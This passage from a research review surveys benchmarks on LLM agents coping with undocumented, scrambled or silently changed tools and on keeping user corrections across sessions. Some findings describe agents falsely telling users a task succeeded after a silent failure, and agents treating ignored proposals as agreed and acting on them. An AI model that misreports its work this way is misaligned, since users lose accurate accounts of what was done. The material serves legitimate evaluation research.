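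Their benchmark, from February 2026, has three environments. One tests documentation opacity by removing the names and some or all of the descriptions of simple functions, such as one that fetches the weather. The other two test intrinsic opacity. In chess, the agent picks one of several unlabelled engines to suggest each move instead of choosing the move itself. In web research, it has nine search tools that each cover a different part of a fixed collection of documents.

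Hallinan and colleagues also propose a learning method, ToolObserver. The agent attempts whole tasks, a second model reads a record of the attempts and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the cycle repeats. For chess and web research, the agent practises on separate training problems, and the second model sees the right answers or a score. An older method, Play2Prompt, tries out each tool separately before the work starts. Another, EasyTool, condenses existing documentation, so it doesn't help with undocumented tools.

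When the functions had no documentation, GPT-5 completed 80% of the calls with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt. ToolObserver needed about three or four rounds. Play2Prompt used 7.5 times as many tokens on exploration, mostly because it tested hundreds of functions that the tasks didn't need. The table shows how much of the gap ToolObserver closed for GPT-5 in other settings.

| Setting | Measure | Hidden documentation | Learned documentation | True documentation |
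|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a description but no inputs listed | Tasks completed | 0% | 86% | 95% |
| Chess, engines for different phases of the game | Best engine chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, engines of different strength | Best engine chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Nine specialised search tools | Correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| The same nine plus a general search tool | Correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

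ToolObserver recovered 0.3 points of the gap in the last row, which Hallinan and colleagues describe as a significant portion. That is a twentieth of the gap, or about two of the 747 questions, so it could easily be chance.

The test with three chess engines of different strength is more revealing. One engine is simply better than the others, so an agent that guessed would choose it a third of the time. GPT-5 chose it less often than that even after practice, because the learned descriptions recommend the weakest engine for spotting immediate tactical chances and the strongest for steadying a bad position, and never mention that one is stronger. In the version with phase specialists, the description of the opening engine recommends it for endgames, where it moves at random. Hallinan and colleagues cite some of these descriptions as evidence that the method learns nuances, but several look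 more like spurious patterns. The feedback was an evaluation of the board after ten moves, during which the agent might have used several engines, so it would have been hard to tell which one had helped.

This is a different weakness from the one in Patel's saxophone story. The lesson "always use the third engine" fits easily in a note, and GPT-5 followed it perfectly when the documentation contained it, but failed to discover it on its own. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may draw better conclusions from the same games.

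Simple facts about a tool are easier to collect. In *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026), an agent calls its tools once, saves what they return, and looks up the saved results in later tasks. On 400 tasks that the researchers wrote after submitting the paper, the method raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 6.17 points and Qwen3-8B's by 6.50.

### Scrambled tools

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, August 2026) simulates a computer system with 28 tools for jobs such as listing files or testing a network connection, but gives the agent almost no clues about what each tool does. Each tool has a random name like "fn_efc8" and meaningless labels for its inputs and outputs. If the agent calls a tool with the wrong inputs, the error message lists the labels it expects. Each episode has five tasks in one continuous session, with up to 100 actions per task.

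On average, 15 models completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes with the normal names and 32% with scrambled names. Most of the models had evidently relied on the names to work out what the tools did. Several completed no episodes with scrambled names, but Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash still completed every one.

The researchers then added three difficulties. They reassigned the names of seven of the 28 tools between tasks, made 15% of valid calls fail at random, as a bad connection might, and required some tasks to be finished within ten actions of a certain step. With all three at once, average completion was 3%. Two-thirds of the paper's headline drop, from 93% to 3%, came from the initial scrambling of tool names, before these difficulties were added. Reassigning names between tasks barely affected whether the strongest models finished, but it did affect the average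 number of actions they needed per task.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names fixed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names reassigned | Sonnet 5, names fixed | Sonnet 5, names reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 24.3 | 7.0 | 43.2 |

An agent that knows the tools needs five actions for a typical task: four calls and one to submit the answer. When the tool names stayed fixed, Gemini was within one action of that by the fifth task, with no documentation or teacher. When the names kept changing, Gemini improved only slightly after the second task, and Sonnet did not improve at all.

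Toh and colleagues point out that the agents could have recovered with much less trial and error by using what they already knew. Suppose an agent has noted that tool A reads files, B tests the network and C lists users. It calls A to read a file and gets a list of users. That was C's job, so C must now do something else, and the agent should try it next. C now tests the network, which was B's job, so the agent tries B and finds that it reads files. This method always leads to the right tool here because each reassignment moves the seven tools around in a single loop.

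Following the chain takes at most six extra calls. Four of the 28 tools are needed for each task, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is

1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4) ≈ 0.71,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tools from n. The expected cost is therefore 0.71 × 6, or about 4.25 extra calls per task. Gemini actually spent 23.7 extra actions and Sonnet 31.9. After finding that a name had changed, Gemini tried the next name in the chain within three actions 11.0% of the time, and random choice would have done so 10.8% of the time. Sonnet managed 14.1%, against 10.6% for random choice. Having Sonnet reason for longer raised its completion rate with reassigned names from 60% to 100%, but only by making its search less wasteful.

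The agents learned mostly correct information about the tools but barely used it to work out which names had been swapped. Their knowledge was also incomplete. By the end of the first task, Gemini had got a response from about 21 of the 28 tools and Sonnet from 22, while the estimate of 4.25 calls assumes that the agent knows all 28. A real company is also much more likely to give a tool a new name than to swap the names of seven existing ones, so failing to work out the swap is weak evidence of how agents would perform in an office. The extra actions matter more, because an employer would pay for them whatever the cause.

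Keeping structured notes on tools and procedures raised four models' average episode completion rate by 14 percentage points when tool names changed. But with notes, Sonnet 4.5 called tools by outdated names slightly more often (2.76 times per task, up from 2.38).

### Silent changes

When a scrambled tool changes, the agent usually gets an obviously wrong kind of answer. Many ordinary changes are also easy to catch. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested renamed inputs, outdated examples and distracting extra tools. A program that compared each call with the tool's current definition could detect 20 of the 22 resulting failures on one dataset and all 45 on another. A change is much harder to notice when the tool accepts the old call and does the wrong thing.

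In July 2026, *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* said that no one had tested what happens when a tool changes but an agent's memory still holds the old way of using it. Xu, Yin and colleagues published a test that November in *Experience Rot* (2026). They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar lists the people invited to an event in a field called "attendees", and the other calls the field "guests". If the agent uses the wrong field, the service replies that it has accepted the request but stores an event with no participants.

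Six models did the same final tasks under three conditions. Agents with no experience had not done a similar task before. Agents with valid experience had already done one successfully on the same version. Agents with out-of-date experience had done one successfully on the other version, and nobody told them about the switch. Agents could always find the current documentation with one search, but in some tests it was incomplete. For example, it might define priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying which end is urgent.

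| Experience | Incomplete documentation | Complete, but a number has changed meaning | Complete, and the tool definition lists the new field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88% | 100% |
| Valid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Out of date | 23% | 42% | 49% |

The 63% success rate of agents without experience largely reflects guessing. They always got the month right when January was 1, but only 40% of the time when it was 0. Agents with valid experience only had to remember the numbering rule, which the earlier request had given them. Agents with out-of-date experience all began by applying the old rule, and 23% noticed and corrected the result.

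That average combines very different results. With incomplete documentation and out-of-date experience, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded 93% of the time, GLM-5.3-Flash 40%, and the other four models between 0% and 2%. Qwen looked up the stored record after every change it made, and two of the four worst models never did. So this failure depends on whether a model checks its changes, and isn't an inevitable result of having a memory. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026, and all of them ran in a very simple harness.

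### Why agents don't notice

Experience made the agents much less likely to check the documentation. Agents without experience searched it every time it was the only place that listed the fields, but agents with experience, valid or not, searched it in at most 6% of runs. One GLM agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the tool's definition and used the field anyway, reasoning that the tool had accepted it before.

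Nothing later in the task corrected the agents' mistakes. With complete documentation, the agent told the user the job was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs. Among runs that used the old field when the tool's definition listed the new ones, 183 of the 184 that didn't check the result failed, and 94 of the 97 that did check succeeded. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites a similar finding from an experiment with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

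Agents with out-of-date experience did worse the more practice they had had. After one earlier task, 46% of them succeeded, and after ten only 26% did. Psychologists have studied a related weakness in people since the 1940s. Once people have solved several problems with one method, they tend to keep using it even when an easier one would work.

The services in this test were artificial, but real ones also fail silently. Xu and colleagues cite a study of commercial interfaces in which four out of five ignored an input they didn't recognise. They also found that priority 1 means most urgent in some connections to the to-do app Todoist and least urgent in others.

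### Which remedies helped

Xu and colleagues tried several simple remedies on agents with out-of-date experience.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| A version number and a notice that the service has changed | 50% | – |
| A standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | – |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
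| An instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
| The tool returns the stored record after every change | 79% | – |

The standing instruction did harm. Agents followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task but 4% in the final one, apparently because they thought they had already read the documentation. Placing the same sentence next to the request made every agent search, but this didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. Checking the result was the only tested remedy that helped much whether or not the documentation was complete. It took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three for an agent whose experience was still valid.

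In a set of tasks that required some memory of earlier work, out-of-date experience lowered success by 53 points when it was in the conversation and by 27 when it was in a notes file. Agents with a notes file also searched the documentation more often, perhaps because the notes left them less sure of themselves.

Such a test should also let the agent gain its own experience, because hand-written histories can hide most of its failures. When the researchers wrote the history of the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, agents copied the step and succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% when they had done the earlier task themselves.

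### Growing toolsets

Tools can also become harder to use as companies keep adding new ones, even if the existing tools don't change. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, released September 2026) took tasks from existing benchmarks and gave agents a catalogue of tools that grew in stages, while the old tools stayed the same.

On 454 office tasks, GPT-5 passed 26.0% when it had only the tools listed as necessary for each task and 30.2% when it had the growing catalogue of tools, possibly because the lists left out tools useful for looking around or checking. But the catalogue nearly tripled token use, and success on earlier tasks fell as it grew. This is negative backward transfer with no change to the model or its memory. The size of the loss is unclear because Ke and colleagues put it at 12.1% in their overview and at no more than 5.3% in their summary table.

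Memory helped on the office tasks, where the best method, MemToolAgent, raised the pass rate to 38.6%. On 63 harder software tasks, most memory methods did worse than no memory. When MemToolAgent practised each office task with only the tools that task needed, it did just as well later with the full catalogue (39.1%) and finished in 18 hours instead of 24. It may therefore be sensible for employers to introduce an agent to their tools a few at a time.

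### Experience that is partly out of date

A real update usually leaves most of what an employee knows intact. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ReScopeBench, which tests agents on this kind of change. It has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, including cinema booking, hospital appointments and purchasing. The tool descriptions explain how to make a call but not how the workplace is organised or what its rules are. The benchmark includes 26 unannounced changes. In the purchasing system, for example, four kinds of order start to need a different authorisation tool, while receipts and invoices work as before.

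Each of 20 models did a stateless run and a stateful run, in which it kept its notes, skills and searchable history. Scores run from 0 to 100. The last column shows the normalized gain, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Stateless | Stateful | Stateful, first task after a change | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 70% |
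| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 15% |

These gains are very large compared with the best average in Continual Learning Bench, which was about 25%. Part of the difference comes from the test's design, because Huang and colleagues limit how much an agent can look up in each task, and an agent with no memory often reaches the limit before it finishes. But GPT-5.4's normalized gain here is somewhat lower than the 20% it had with its full history in Continual Learning Bench, so the high figures for newer models probably reflect real improvement in learning, not just an easier test. That would fit Greenblatt's expectation that the gap narrows from one model to the next, though the harnesses and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

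The agents were slower to correct their notes than to write them. After the first task affected by a change, even Gemini 4 Argon had recorded only 38% of the new information. In a subset of cases where agents had known the old facts, they had recorded 21% of the replacements after one task and 65% after four. They kept about 90% of what was still true. Some of the delay was unavoidable because the agents hadn't yet come across the change. In a file-delivery application, where the researchers could trace this, agents recorded the new fact correctly as soon as they saw it in 104 of 118 cases, though some lost it later. One agent wrote the new identifiers in its memory file but left the old ones in a skill file, so its notes contradicted each other.

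ReScopeBench gives a much more favourable picture of experienced agents than *Experience Rot*, but both can be right. In ReScopeBench, only some of the agent's knowledge goes out of date, tight limits make the task hard for a newcomer, and the agent can tell from the tools' responses that something is different. In *Experience Rot*, Xu and colleagues changed the one detail that mattered, let newcomers look up the answer, and had the service accept the mistake. An agent in a real office will meet both kinds of change, but nobody has published how common each is.

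### What a tool test should measure

A single success rate would hide most of these differences. A tester can measure how fast an agent first learns by counting the calls it makes before it works almost as efficiently as an agent with the true documentation. ScrambleToolBench comes closest to this measurement, and the best models it tested reached that level in about five tasks. The tester should also read the agent's notes, because the chess results show that a score can rise while the notes are wrong.

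To test whether an agent reuses what it has learned about its tools, the tester should compare stateful and stateless runs on new tasks with the same tools, counting tool calls as well as successes. In ScrambleToolBench with fixed tool names, the strongest models finished every task, so only the falling number of calls showed that they were learning.

For recovery, the tester should make one silent change and then leave the tools alone long enough for the agent to settle down. ScrambleToolBench can't measure this because the names move again before every task. ReScopeBench does measure it, with a score for how soon an agent's notes are fully correct again:

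recovery timeliness = 100 × (L − τ + 1) / L

L is the number of tasks before the next change or the end of the sequence, and τ is the task after which the notes are correct. An agent that needs three tasks scores 75 if L is 8 and 87.5 if L is 16, even though it recovers equally fast in both cases. The number of tasks would be easier to interpret. Correct notes also don't guarantee correct work, so the tester should count how many tasks it takes for the success rate and number of calls to return to their earlier levels, and how often the agent wrongly reports success in the meantime. The natural comparison is with a fresh agent that starts right after the change. As long as the experienced agent does worse than the fresh one, the employer would be better off wiping its memory.

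## Keeping feedback across sessions and weeks

Wiping an agent's memory would also delete whatever its users had taught it. A manager who corrects a new employee expects to do so once. Many corrections express one person's preference or one firm's custom, so the agent couldn't have learned them in training, and nothing in the work reminds it of them. An agent that forgets a manager's request from last month gets no signal until the manager notices, whereas forgetting which column holds the price may at least produce an error message.

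### One correction, six steps

Suppose the agent that prepares the weekly sales report also emails each branch its figures. One Monday the manager says, "Run anything for Leeds past me first, they've got the auditors in." Six things have to go right for the agent to follow this instruction.

1. The agent notices that this is a lasting instruction and not just a comment on today's email.
2. It stores the instruction somewhere that will outlast the session.
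3. It gives the instruction the right scope: every message to Leeds, including stock lists and rotas, but no other branch, and only until the audit ends.
4. Three weeks later, when someone asks it to send a new returns form to all branches, it finds the note, although the request mentions neither Leeds nor auditors.
5. It obeys the note and holds back the Leeds copy, even if it has done fifty other things since reading it.
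6. When the manager says that the auditors have gone, it drops the rule, along with any copies in other files.

If each of the first five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would hold back the Leeds email only 59% of the time. The manager would see the same mistake whichever step failed, but improving the agent's search would help only if the agent had written the note.

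### What agents write down

People seldom phrase a correction as a rule. *I Built a Self-Improving AI Agent. Here Is What Made It Learn* (Jozefiak, 2026) gives examples such as "Use plain text here", which could apply to one document or to all of them. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell which is meant, using 192 instructions they wrote around complaints from real logs. Their system stored 113 of the 120 lasting instructions and none of the 48 that concerned only the current task. It also held back all 24 whose scope was unclear. The test instructions follow eight fixed patterns, so real remarks are probably messier.

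Agreement may be harder to recognise than complaint. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at 395 cases in real chatbot conversations where the assistant proposed a way to proceed. Users explicitly accepted 7% of the proposals, went along with 41% without saying so, and ignored 24%. Always waiting for explicit agreement would make an agent tiresome to use, but an agent that treats silence as agreement will do things users didn't ask for.

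Chen and colleagues then built a test of this, released in October 2026. It replays 18 past sessions, spread over a simulated two to five months, in which an assistant proposes standing arrangements, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version, and in another ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, went through these sessions and wrote their own notes.

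| Agent and model | Ignored proposals that it stored | Of those, recorded as confirmed or as fact | Stored limits of scope that it kept | Revised arrangements still on file in the old form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | 73% | 27% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 59% | 47% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The figures of 86% to 100% apply only to the proposals that the agents stored. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all ignored proposals that the agents noted as settled by the user, which is still large at 19% to 63%. These notes affected what the agents did. With Qwen, turning memory on made Hermes carry out ignored proposals 14 percentage points more often, and OpenJarvis 11 points.

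How often an agent loses the limits on an instruction depends heavily on its design. OpenJarvis extracts facts one turn at a time and has no place to record a limit, so it lost nearly all of them. Hermes reviews each whole session and kept most limits, but it often left the old version of an arrangement in its notes after the user had changed it. In the Leeds example, OpenJarvis might well have recorded that the manager wants to approve every email, while Hermes would more likely have kept the limit to Leeds but continued asking for approval after the auditors left. Both agents ran on small, cheap models with reasoning turned off, so stronger models may keep better notes.

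Agents also record users' doubtful claims as facts. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a user press a claim in one chat, such as that throwing belongings away is never the right way to tidy a room. They then opened a new chat and asked for something the claim could distort, such as a decluttering guide for a client. Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, the later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% the note left out that the claim came from the user.

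The agents chose what to save, so part of the gap may exist because they saved claims they already found convincing. Differences between tasks can't explain much of it, because within the same task, runs that saved the claim still failed 28.4 percentage points more often. Some of the claims are contestable opinions rather than falsehoods. For half of the underlying claims, the "right" answer is the top comment on an online advice forum. Newer models do much better overall. Under Hermes, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But for the newest models in four families, the rate was still 40.8% when the agent had saved the claim, compared with 16.8% when it hadn't.

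### Finding the note again

A memory system can store a correct note and then fail to retrieve it when the agent needs it. Chen and colleagues checked whether a reader could tell from an agent's memory that the user had accepted a proposal. With A-Mem, a system that stores conversations as linked notes, the reader could tell from 94% of what the system stored and from none of what it retrieved. Retrieval failed because people accept a proposal with a few words like "perfect, do that", which don't match a search for the proposal's topic. LangMem, which condenses conversations into memories, lost nothing at retrieval, but 46% of its errors came from leaving the acceptance out of its notes.

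Finding relevant notes also gets harder as they accumulate. Zhou and colleagues had a model pick the rules relevant to each of 16 tasks from libraries of different sizes. With 47 rules it found 93.3% of the relevant ones, and with 497 it found 80.0%. The share of its selections that were relevant fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. An agent that gained two rules each working day would have about 500 after a year, and would miss one in five of the rules relevant to a task.

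### Obeying a note that is in view

*TellOnce* found that agents often repeat a corrected mistake even when the correction is in their context. Zhou and colleagues took 32 long transcripts from one person's use of coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases of the user correcting the agent, such as "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 checks of whether the agent followed the user's preferences. The agents' memory contained only corrections from the other cases. Six models did the tasks under five conditions.

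| What the agent had | Checks passed | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% | – |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% | 16% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% | 33% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% | 34% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit checks | 70.1% | 56% |

The last column is the normalized gain, calculated from the averages. With Mem0, agents broke the user's preferences in 57.5% of the checks. Better retrieval alone wouldn't have prevented most of these failures, because agents with every rule in their context still failed 45% of the checks. Some acknowledged the correction or repeated it in their plan, then finished the task without following it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task.

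These rates probably exaggerate how often agents ignore an ordinary instruction, because the researchers chose preferences that had caused friction more than once, all from one user. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found in a separate experiment that agents follow instructions less reliably as a session goes on. They broke a standing instruction at least once in 65.7% of runs, typically by the fourth function they wrote. An agent like this might hold back the first email to Leeds but send a later one. After the first lapse, agents still followed the instruction 55.0% of the time, so they hadn't simply lost it.

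To fix this, Zhou and colleagues turn each correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions, and where possible into a check that runs while the agent works. For the Leeds rule, a check could inspect each outgoing email and block the send command if the address belonged to that branch. A program can handle simple checks like a word limit, and another model judges the rest. If the agent fails a check, the system can have it revise its work up to three times. If a rule can't be reliably checked, it stays in the context as advice.

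The researchers tested the whole system with three users simulated by language models, each with hidden preferences. The simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze each agent's memory and gave the agents new tasks without corrections. In ClawArena, agents work in a set of files that changes along the way. In MemoryArena, as used here, they plan group trips. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference that applied. PGMem is a rival memory system that stores memories in a graph.

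| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce rules as text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
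| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

With the two GPT models, most of the improvement came from writing better rules, although the researchers emphasise the checks. On ClawArena, Luna's violation rate fell by 50 points when it had the relevant rules as plain text and by another 15 with the checks. Mem0 had access to the same kind of feedback but lowered the rate by only 17 points. So a good part of the failure to obey corrections may be a failure to write them down in a usable form. Even with everything switched on, Sol broke at least one preference on 39% of the ClawArena questions.

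Simulated users are imperfect stand-ins for people. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with five real researchers. The simulator was good at choosing when to correct an agent, but its corrections expressed the preference the researcher had in mind only 67% of the time.

They also tried feedback about the quality of the work instead of the user's taste. After learning from 60 coding tasks, agents produced slightly better first attempts at 49 new ones. Luna's score rose from 36.4 to 38.2 points and Sol's from 37.0 to 38.6. Teaching an agent to delete its debug files seems much easier than teaching it to program better, as one would expect if notes carry facts and habits but not skill. *MemoryBench* (2025) tests this harder kind of learning more broadly. Its simulated users give feedback on tasks in several languages, subject areas and formats, and systems have to use that feedback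 to improve how they do the work. The memory systems it tested were far from using the feedback effectively or efficiently. That result is a year old, and the paper acknowledges that simulated feedback could bias it.

### Does a repaired mistake stay repaired?

An agent that gets something right after a correction may just have been lucky. Two measures with confusingly similar names help here. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. If an agent has the same chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, then for that task

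pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 0.8 chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 0.992, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.512. An employer who has already corrected a mistake cares about pass^k. This measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 50%, while an agent with an even chance on every task has a pass^3 of 12.5%.

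*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich et al., 2026) uses pass^k to test a method called Self-Direction. When an agent fails a task, it reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done. It then trains a small low-rank adapter on them, which takes about a minute and a half. Each lesson gets its own adapter, and the system chooses one by comparing the new task's description with those of past tasks.

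They retested the agent three times on each of 185 tasks it had previously failed, allowing up to two attempts each time. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Tasks solved | Retrying without a lesson | With Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| At the first encounter | 42 (22.7%) | 52 (28.1%) |
| At the first and second | 22 (11.9%) | 40 (21.6%) |
| At all three (pass^3) | 18 (9.7%) | 35 (18.9%) |

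The lessons helped the agent keep solving tasks it had solved once. Of the 52 tasks it solved at the first encounter with Self-Direction, 35 stayed solved, compared with 18 of 42 without it. That is nearly double, but the agent still couldn't reliably do 150 of the 185 tasks. Of the 17 additional tasks that stayed solved, 13 came from GAIA, a set of research questions, and only one came from Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line.

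Kansal and colleagues also compared training a lesson into the weights with giving the model the same lesson as text, which the workplace tests did not do. On GAIA, training the lessons into adapters raised success by 10.3 points more than putting them in the context. This is some of the best evidence so far for Patel's view that lessons should end up in the weights, but it comes from a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-27B, and a stronger one might make better use of the text. The method is also awkward for an employer, because it tries every task without any lesson first and loads an adapter only after a failure. Somebody or something has to catch the mistake each time, which would be too late for an email that has already been sent.

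### Withdrawing a correction

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that earlier memory benchmarks barely tested what happens when users update, correct or withdraw something they said. In Chen and colleagues' scenarios where users replaced an agreed arrangement with a new one, agents that had the full conversation acted correctly 74% of the time, while agents using the four memory systems did so between 40% and 59% of the time.

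Mao and colleagues compared several ways of undoing a claim that an agent had saved. The table gives the percentage of later answers on the same subject that failed because they relied on the claim, averaged over four measures.

| What happened between the two chats | Hermes | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| The user took the claim back in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| The user asked the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
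| An instruction told the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

Asking for a change to the note worked about twice as well as a spoken retraction. But about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two requests to fix them, so a manager who wants a rule removed should check the file. Treating every note as unverified worked best. It would presumably weaken good instructions too, but Mao and colleagues didn't measure whether it did. They ran this experiment with only one model, MiniMax-M3.

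Agents should drop many rules that nobody has withdrawn. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five old mistakes by coding agents, with and without the fix for each. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of those it avoided the old mistake even without the fix. The model had improved and no longer needed those three rules. Someone measuring retention who saw only the runs with the fix would have credited the agent's memory for all three.

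### Following real users

Real users change their minds, get bored, and sometimes give up on correcting the agent. The closest thing to a multi-week trial with a group of users tested an emotional support companion, not a work agent. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed 19 people for 14 days and 1,093 sessions, or about four sessions per person per day. The companion carried their corrections forward in its memory. In interviews, six people said it took in their feedback, while nine described corrections that didn't last or said they had stopped correcting it. Participants rated its guided conversations as more helpful over the two weeks, so rising satisfaction can hide forgotten corrections.

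Other studies with real people are shorter. *Tailored to you* (2026) had participants seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days and randomly assigned some of them to a version without memory. The design is worth copying, but the study examined the effects of personalisation, not whether corrections last. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) also ran for five days, and only four of its seven participants finished. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), people rated how well agents remembered their preferences over three sessions, and they gave agents with memory higher ratings. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) describes an eighteen-month study of how fifteen older adults used voice assistants, but that study aimed to detect cognitive change in the users.

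For longer periods, the evidence on work agents comes from individuals. Jozefiak has run a personal agent since October 2025 and says that six months of corrections, saved for later sessions, gradually replaced the long instructions he used to write. He doesn't report how many corrections held, and he sells kits based on the system. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi kept much better records, which list 118 failures over six weeks by three agent tools working on one person's files. After a fix, 39 failures happened again, 8 did not recur for at least seven days, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown.

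The figure of 39 out of 47 overstates how often agents forget corrections. For 57 of the failures, the fix only repaired the affected file and taught the agent nothing. A recurrence also counts as soon as it happens, while a success takes a week to establish. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) instead makes forgetting look too rare. It reports no recurrences of nine coding mistakes in 74 "session-exposures". That total appears to count every later session once for each rule, whether or not the mistake could have come up, and no rule had more than ten later sessions.

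Simulations can nominally cover more time. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) ran a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) through up to 365 simulated days of shopping tasks to test whether a decline in its performance was temporary. The table compares how much time each study covers.

| Study | Source of the feedback | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, repeated corrections | One real user's logs | Two months of logs, but no waiting period before the test |
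| Zhou and colleagues, main test | Simulated users | No waiting period |
| Kansal and colleagues | Results of the tasks | Three encounters, with no reported gap |
| Chen and colleagues | Scripted conversations | Two to five simulated months |
| Mao and colleagues | Scripted conversations | Two sessions, one straight after the other |
| *MemoryBench* | Simulated users | No real waiting period |
| *Learning through Discernment* | Simulated users | 14 to 365 simulated days |
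| *MultiSessionCollab* | Real participants | Three sessions |
| *Tailored to you* | Real participants | Five days |
| *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* | Seven real people, four of whom finished | Five days |
| Quan and colleagues | 19 real people | 14 days |
| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi | One real user | Six weeks |
| Jozefiak | One real user | Six months, without measurements |

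Nobody seems to have published a study that follows people for several weeks while they correct an agent at work and then measures whether the agent still follows the corrections.

### A test at 1, 7 and 28 days

Such a study would have to specify the work the agent does between checks as well as the number of days. An agent that keeps its lessons in a text file and does nothing for four weeks should behave on day 28 as it did on day 1, because the file doesn't change. A correction is at risk when the agent adds hundreds of other notes, condenses old ones, meets tools that have changed, or gets a new model. If the agent updates its weights, each new lesson might also overwrite an earlier one.

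A reasonable version would use about 100 corrections, spread over the first two weeks, and track each for 28 days from when it is given. A person gives each correction once, in ordinary words, during a real task. About half should be lasting and general, a quarter should have a limit like the one about Leeds, and a quarter should apply only to the task in hand. The agent then does at least ten unrelated tasks every working day, or about 200 in four weeks, and nobody repeats the correction or hints at it.

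After 1, 7 and 28 days, the agent gets a new task to which the correction applies and a similar one to which it doesn't. It passes only if it gets both right, so it can't pass by asking permission for everything. Testers should run each check on a copy of the agent and then delete the copy. Otherwise the check on day 1 would act as a reminder for day 7.

Two comparisons are needed on each day. One copy of the agent does all the same work but never receives the correction, which shows how often the model would behave correctly anyway. Another has the correction pasted next to the request, which shows how well it obeys when it doesn't have to remember. Then

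retention = (F − N) / (R − N)

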